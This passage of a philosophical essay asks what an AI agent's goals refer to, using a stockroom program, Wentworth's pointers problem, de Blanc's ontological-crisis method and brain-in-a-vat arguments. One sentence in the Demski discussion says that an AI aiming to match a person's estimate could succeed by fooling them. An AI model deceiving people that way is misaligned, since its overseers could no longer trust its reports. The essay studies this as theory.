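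| Shared structure fixes it | Disrupting the match between model and shelf should make the program fail | Disrupting the match between model and pictures should make it fail |
| The best interpretation fixes it | It wants boxes, if its other choices agree | It wants a full picture, if its other choices agree |
| A program has no aboutness of its own | The tool has done what the owner wanted | The tool has gone wrong |

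Finding the right variables to alter would be the difficult part in a large network. The first Othello probes tested for black and white, but the network was using "mine" and "yours". Similarly, a stockroom network might have no separate variable for the number of boxes, only one for the number the clerk will find. The two numbers would match on most days, so the investigator would have to add days on which the clerk miscounts to tell which one the network represents.

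## Goals whose objects are missing, redescribed or simulated

The owner can test whether the program pursues the shelf or a picture of it only if the shelf exists. But a model can be wrong about what exists, as well as about how much of it there is. Suppose the plans for the shop once included a cellar shelf that nobody built, and the program's model still has an entry for it, with a count of 0 and a target of 100. Every Monday the program orders 100 boxes for the cellar, and the clerks send them back.

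### Seeking what is not there

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposes a definition of purpose meant to cover both animals and machines and to depend only on what an outside observer can see. It calls behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed at a final condition in which the animal or machine reaches a definite correlation in time or space with another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this definition, but a clock doesn't, because its movement has no final condition to reach.

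On their account, purposeful behaviour needs negative feedback, which means that the machine uses signals from the goal to reduce the error in its behaviour. The signals don't have to continue throughout the movement. A frog strikes at a fly too quickly to correct the movement by sight, so any signals from the fly have to come before the strike.

The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that people often look for things that aren't there. An absent thing sends no signals, and nobody can be correlated with it. Israel Scheffler later gave the objection its best-known example, a cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole. In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor objected to almost everything in the 1943 paper, including their use of the word "correlation".

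The 1943 account already allows for some absence of the goal's object. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be, which Rosenblueth and colleagues count as predictive feedback. But the cat's prediction starts from a mouse it can see, whereas an agent with a model can do without the object. The stockroom program subtracts its stored count for the cellar from its target, and both numbers exist whether or not the shelf does. The error that drives the orders is a difference between two internal states, and the shelf's absence only explains why no signal ever corrects the count.

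The biologist Ernst Mayr made a similar change to the theory of goals in living things. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) explains Mayr's view that a process is goal-directed because a program, usually a genetic one, encodes its endpoint in advance, and that feedback only makes the process more precise. Ernest Nagel objected that we can't observe these programs, so we must be judging goals by behaviour. Okasha replies that how we recognise a goal and what makes something a goal are separate questions. That seems right, and it means the Monday orders can have a goal even though anyone who searched the cellar would find nothing for them to be directed at.

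This explanation doesn't support the model version of the argument from internal access. Even if a stored number is enough to produce the orders for the cellar, it doesn't follow that the orders for the real shelf are only about a stored number, just as a letter sent to a house that burned down doesn't show that other letters are addressed to their own envelopes.

A causal theorist can't explain what the cellar goal is about by pointing to a shelf that made the count change, because there is no shelf. The best reply is to build the content out of parts that do have causes, "shelf" and "cellar", as Harnad builds "zebra" out of "horse" and "stripes". A supporter of the structural view can use the cellar's position on the floor plan to say what the goal is about. On the functional view, the ordering routine has the function of filling shelves and is failing to perform it. An interpretationist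 would attribute to the program the false belief that the cellar has a shelf. A clerk could test whether the program wants only a high number in its own entry by reporting that there is no shelf. If it wanted boxes on a cellar shelf, it would stop ordering or ask somebody to build the shelf, provided that it can take in the report.

An agent can also have a goal before it has found anything the goal applies to. Hibbard says that if the designer's description of the goal matches nothing in the agent's learned model, the agent fails or keeps searching its environment.

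### The happiness of ghosts

The cellar has no shelf, but shelves exist elsewhere, so it is clear enough what would count as one. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) considers goals about a kind of thing that may not exist anywhere.

The post begins with an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in a country that few people hear about. The person ranks this world as high as the others unless the pictures show the genocide. If some pictures show mass graves, probably in news broadcasts, the AI might learn only that the person prefers genocides that stay out of the news. The person ranks the worlds by their estimate of how good each one is, but they care about what actually happens there.

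Wentworth models the person as an agent that chooses the action $a$ with the highest expected utility:

$$\max_a\; \mathbb{E}\big[u(X) \mid \mathrm{do}(a)\big].$$

Here $X$ stands for the variables in the agent's own causal model, and $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means the agent takes action $a$ rather than just observing it. Most of the variables are hidden and concern things like trees, cars and other people's happiness.

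An agent never has to evaluate most of the terms in its utility function. If its utility is a sum $f_1(X_1) + f_2(X_2) + f_3(X_3)$ and a decision affects only $X_3$, it can compare the options by $f_3(X_3)$ and ignore the rest. People can therefore value the happiness of strangers they will never think about, though nobody could learn this from their choices. People may also never find out whether they got what they wanted. Someone might pay a worker to etch their name on a plaque that will leave the solar system on a spacecraft. The buyer cares whether the name is on the plaque, but if the worker leaves it off, the buyer may never find out.

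The view that a goal set on a hidden variable is a goal about the world faces a difficulty, because hidden variables belong to a model and may not correspond to anything outside it. Suppose someone wants ghosts to be happy, and doesn't just want to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, an AI trying to help this person can use the person's model, which is wrong about the world, or its own better model, in which the person's utility function has nothing to apply to. For this reason, Wentworth calls talk of values "actually being satisfied" a type error, a programmer's term for giving a function the wrong kind of input, such as a word when it needs a number.

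The pointers problem is to say which functions of which variables, in the environment or in another model, correspond to the hidden variables in the agent's model, and what "correspond" means.

Taken literally, the claim about type errors would rule out sensible questions. The program's count is also a variable in a model, so asking whether there were actually 40 boxes would be a type error too, yet after the theft that question had a correct answer, which was no. Wentworth doesn't go that far. He thinks the concept of a tree does point to something, because examining one tree helps anyone predict the next, even an alien with a very different model. He later tried to make this precise with a theorem about natural latents. The claim is more convincing as a warning that "actually satisfied" has no definite meaning until somebody has explained how the variable is connected to the world, and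 that some variables have no such connection.

Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, notes that it might not matter if the ghosts a person cares about don't exist. No ghosts are then unhappy, and a person who already knows how they would want to live in a world without ghosts has values that still apply. The problem is worse if the person's other values depend on ghosts, for example if they tell the truth, work hard and refrain from murdering their relatives, all to please the ghosts of their ancestors. On learning that there are no ghosts, they might keep these rules without the explanation, drop the rules too and keep only things like physical pleasure and dancing, or try to work out which rules they would have come to value anyway. An AI could perhaps predict which they would do, but they might not trust their own first reaction and would want help thinking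 it through.

Demski's other example is depression, which people talk about as one hidden condition, although many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce each other. Suppose the stockroom program similarly explains its losses by a single hidden variable, "the thief", and has the goal of keeping the thief out, when the losses actually come from damp, mice and a clerk's bad arithmetic. A consultant with a better model, which has no variable for a thief, wants to help. The consultant shouldn't try to persuade the program that the thief has gone, and following its model by buying a stronger lock would work poorly. Most people would say that the consultant should reduce the losses, but this assumes that the program cared about the thief because of the losses.

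Wentworth suggests looking for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski doubts that a good one always exists, and thinks the standard should come from whoever is being helped. Someone can believe that an AI's estimate of a variable tracks the truth better than their own, just as they can believe that a psychiatrist with a Nobel Prize for work on depression is a better judge of depression than they are. The AI should aim at the truth in this sense, because an AI that aimed to agree with the person's estimate could succeed by fooling them. This still relies on the "true value" of a variable that may not have one, and Demski accepts that in such cases it is up to us what counts as a more accurate model.

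Vanessa Kosoy, in her review of Wentworth's post, says that it leaves out learning. People don't have one fixed model, so their goals have to apply to every hypothesis they might come to accept. Her agent starts with a deliberately incomplete model, which has a set of states $S_{\text{ont}}$ and a reward $r$ for each, but leaves open much of how the states change. Every hypothesis has its own more detailed states $S$ and comes with a map $\iota$ from $S$ to $S_{\text{ont}}$ that is consistent with how both sets of states change. The reward for a detailed state $s$ is then

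$$r(\iota(s)).$$

In the stockroom example, the incomplete model might contain only the number of boxes on the shelf. One hypothesis might add thieves and another mice, but each would still include the number of boxes, so the target applies under both.

This removes much of the apparent paradox of having a goal defined by a false model. It works less well for discoveries that the incomplete model didn't allow for. A person whose incomplete model allows for zero ghosts can learn that there are none, but someone whose model includes an ancestor's mood in every state can't consider that possibility. Kosoy also leaves open what such an agent can be sure of learning when two hypotheses predict the same observations.

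### From boxes to pallets to atoms

Suppose the supplier starts delivering on pallets of 25 boxes, and the program changes to a model that counts pallets. The target of 100 boxes becomes 4 pallets, which works until a pallet arrives with only 20 boxes. Changing to a model of atoms is harder. The new model has no entry for boxes, and its possible arrangements of atoms include boxes half crushed or hanging over the edge of the shelf, which the old model could not describe.

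A goal about readings would survive both changes. De Blanc (2011) notes in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that an agent with such a goal avoids the problem, because the observations it could receive stay the same whatever it believes about their causes. This is perhaps the best practical argument for such goals. De Blanc still finds them unsatisfactory, because designers care about changes in the world, not the reward signal.

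His alternative is to build a map $\varphi$ from new states to old ones and score each new state $y$ through it:

$$U'(y) = \sum_x \varphi(x \mid y)\, U(x).$$

The map can be uncertain, so a new state may correspond to one old state with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3. To choose $\varphi$, the method also uses a second map, $\psi$, from the old states back to the new ones, and makes each model imitate the other as closely as possible:

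1. Take a state in the new model and translate it into the old model with $\varphi$.
2. Use the old model to predict what an action would do.
3. Translate the result back with $\psi$ and compare it with the new model's own prediction.
4. Do the same in the other direction, and compare what the two models predict the agent will observe.

The best pair of maps has the smallest total mismatch, which de Blanc measures by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Active inference uses the same measure to compare predicted and preferred observations.

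He tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent first thinks the corridor has four locations, then discovers it has five. In the best result from ten runs, the new middle location corresponded to each of the two old middle ones with a probability of about one half. The right-hand end kept its utility of 1 and everywhere else had 0, as most people would expect.

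A smaller example shows what the method relies on. Suppose the old model of the shelf has two states, low (worth 0) and full (worth 10). A delivery makes the shelf full, and a day's sales make it low. The camera shows a gap when the shelf is low and no gap when it is full. The new model adds a third state, half full, and each delivery or day's sales now moves the shelf by one level. The best map pairs low with low and full with full. If the map sends "half full" to "full" with probability $q$, a half-full shelf is worth $10q$.

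Now suppose that a half-full shelf shows a gap half the time, depending on where the boxes stand. The mismatch in what the two models predict for the camera is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{2(1-q)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{2q},$$

which is smallest at $q = \tfrac{1}{2}$, so half a shelf is worth 5. If a half-full shelf always shows a gap, the mismatch is $\ln\frac{1}{1-q}$, which is smallest at $q = 0$, and half a shelf is worth nothing. The terms for deliveries and sales don't change either answer.

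The shelf and the customers are the same in both versions, and only the camera's view is different. So a goal that was originally about the shelf depends partly on readings once the method has transferred it. The owner might think a half-full shelf is nearly as good as a full one, because customers can still buy what they want, but neither model contains this information.

In other cases, the method doesn't give a single answer. De Blanc requires the map to depend only on the models' structure, not on how the states are labelled. Suppose the old model has two sealed bays, the boxes are in one of them, and the only action moves them to the other. The camera can't see into either bay. If the goal is to have the boxes in the left-hand bay, a map that swaps the bays does as well as one that doesn't, so the program may end up trying to put the boxes in the right-hand bay. This is Newman's objection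 again, and the remedy is again to identify one of the states, for example with a sign that the camera can read. De Blanc's search program also stopped at several different maps that no small change would improve. He calls the method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computing for large models.

Whether a tie like this matters depends on what fixes content. If the old entry for the left bay referred to that bay because of its causes or function, one of the two maps is right, and the program could discover that it had chosen the wrong one. On a purely structural view, there is nothing more to discover. The strangest consequence comes if the goal was about the model itself, because then the old goal ends when the program deletes the entry, and any goal in the new model is a replacement. An interpretationist would look at what the program orders next, and someone who thinks the goal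 is really the owner's would ask the owner.

Borderline cases can help distinguish these views. Suppose a crushed box arrives, and the program was rewarded in training for boxes that customers bought. On Millikan's account, there is a reason not to count the crushed box, while on Neander's, the answer depends on what the program's detector responds to.

### A stockroom that exists only in software

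Vending-Bench gives a language model a business whose goods exist only in a simulation. Suppose the stockroom program has also worked in a simulation since the day it started. A computer stores the number of boxes on a simulated shelf and sends the program a picture of them as camera input. When the program orders 60 boxes, the computer adds 60 to the stored number, and the program's count reaches 100. Has the program achieved its goal, or is its goal about real boxes, of which there are none?

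Putnam discussed the human version of this case in *Reason, Truth and History*. He imagined a brain that has always been in a vat, connected to a computer that gives it the experiences of an ordinary life. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A word refers to a thing only if its user has the right kind of causal connection to things of that kind.
2. The brain has no such connection to vats. Its experiences "of vats" come from features of the computer's program.
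3. So if its word "vat" refers to anything, it refers to something like those features.
4. The brain is not in one of *those*. So if it thinks "I am a brain in a vat", it is wrong.

By the same reasoning, the simulated program's count is about whatever in the computer makes the count change, and the program has achieved its goal. But we can't tell from this argument which feature that is. Both the stored number of boxes and the picture the computer draws from it affect the count, so the problem of near and far causes remains.

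David Chalmers accepts much of this, and in *Reality+* (2022) he also argues that simulated objects are real digital objects, made of bits, that affect each other and whoever interacts with them. Somebody who had lived in a simulation all their life would be right that there were tables in it and wrong only about what tables are ultimately made of, much as people were before anyone discovered atoms.

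On the opposing view, a simulated box is not a kind of box, just as a box in a novel is not. Neil McDonnell and Nathan Wildman argued in 2019 that virtual things are fictional and that the computer's states are props in a game of make-believe, like a doll that stands for a baby in a child's game. On this view, the computer's memory is real but contains no boxes. This fits the way we talk about people who visit a simulation briefly, since they know what a box is and can pretend. It is harder to apply to the program, which has encountered only simulated boxes and isn't pretending.

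Whether the program can be *wrong* about its simulated stock matters more here than the dispute about the word "real", and it depends on how the simulation is built. Suppose the computer simulates the unseen theft, so that the stored number falls from 40 to 28 but the picture stays the same. The program still has a count of 40, and it is very natural to say that the count is wrong by 12. A different computer might store no number and just generate a plausible next picture from the previous ones, in which case there would be nothing behind the picture for the count to be wrong about. With the first computer, the program could have a goal about digital boxes, but with the second it could only have one about pictures, or about boxes that don't exist. An investigator could distinguish the two by looking for a stored quantity that affects later pictures even while it is out of view.

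To apply a theory that depends on function, we also need to know what the simulation was for. If a company trained the program in the simulation because it wanted a good simulated shopkeeper, the count's function is to track simulated boxes. If the company planned to sell the program to real shops, it kept the versions that did well in the simulation because they would probably do well with real boxes. The count's function is then much less clear, for the same reason as with the programs trained by camera and by hand count.

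Faking an agent's signals is still a good way to find out what its behaviour responds to. Okasha discusses Larry Wright's example of plankton that change their depth during the day. An experimenter can use artificial lights to show that the plankton move so as to keep the light around them fairly constant. Wright took this to be the behaviour's goal and thought its function was to maintain the oxygen supply. Okasha thinks the function is more likely to be avoiding predators. In a tank with lamps and no predators, the plankton would achieve the goal Wright identified without becoming any safer, so the experiment shows what controls their movement but not what function it serves.

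### Moving a program between a shop and a simulation

Suppose the original program has worked in Leeds for five years. On a Sunday night, somebody disconnects the camera and the order line and connects the program to a simulation that also shows 40 boxes. On Monday the program orders 60 boxes, as it would have done without the switch.

| What fixes the content | What the count is about on Monday | What it is about five years later |
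|---|---|---|
| The inputs or the model alone | The same kind of reading or entry as before | The same |
| Present causes | Simulated boxes | Simulated boxes |
| Causes during learning | Boxes in Leeds | Simulated boxes, if the program has gone on learning |
| Learned or selected function | Boxes in Leeds | Simulated boxes, if people kept the program for its success with them |
| Structure with a causal anchor | The simulated shelf, if the camera line is the anchor | The simulated shelf |
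| The best interpretation | Boxes in Leeds, if the program would treat the switch as a mistake to correct | Probably simulated boxes |
| The owner's or user's purposes | Whatever the person who moved it wants it to count | Whatever its user then wants |

Since the 1980s, philosophers have discussed a similar case in which someone moves from Earth to Twin Earth without noticing. Tyler Burge and others thought that the traveller's word "water" would at first still refer to the liquid on Earth and gradually come to refer to the one on Twin Earth. For a similar reason, Putnam's argument doesn't apply to an adult whose brain scientists put in a vat last night. That person's word "vat" still refers to vats this morning, so their thought "I am a brain in a vat" is true.

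The gradual view seems right for the general term "box", which the program acquired over years. But "the shelf in front of my camera", like Pengi's "the block I'm pushing", refers to whatever stands in the right relation to the program, so its referent may change on Sunday night. If the program uses both terms, then on Monday it applies its old idea of a box to a new shelf, and on the gradual view its count is wrong by 40, because the simulated shelf has no boxes of the old kind on it.

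In the program's records, the entry for last March is presumably still about Leeds. If the program adds up its sales over ten years, it combines five years of real boxes with five years of simulated ones, so the total is not a count of either, and the program would have no way of detecting this.

An investigator could tell the program what happened on Sunday night and offer to send its orders to Leeds again. If the program has a goal about the shelf in Leeds, it should accept and ask for a new count, since 12 boxes are missing there. A program whose goal is about whatever is in front of its camera has no reason to do either. This test assumes that the program can understand the offer, and the answer might change with time. Some of De Brigard's students who wanted to stay in the experience machine may have been thinking of the people they would leave behind in it.

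Moves in the other direction, from simulation to the world, are more common, because developers often train robots in simulation first. Suppose a shop buys a program trained only on simulated boxes and connects it to a real shelf. The program counts 40 boxes and orders 60 more. If what a count is about depends on what caused the program's counts during training, this first count is about entries in the developer's computer. If the developer has since switched that computer off, the goal's old objects no longer exist. The shop's owner, who has to pay for the 60 boxes, would say that even the first count was about the boxes on the shelf.
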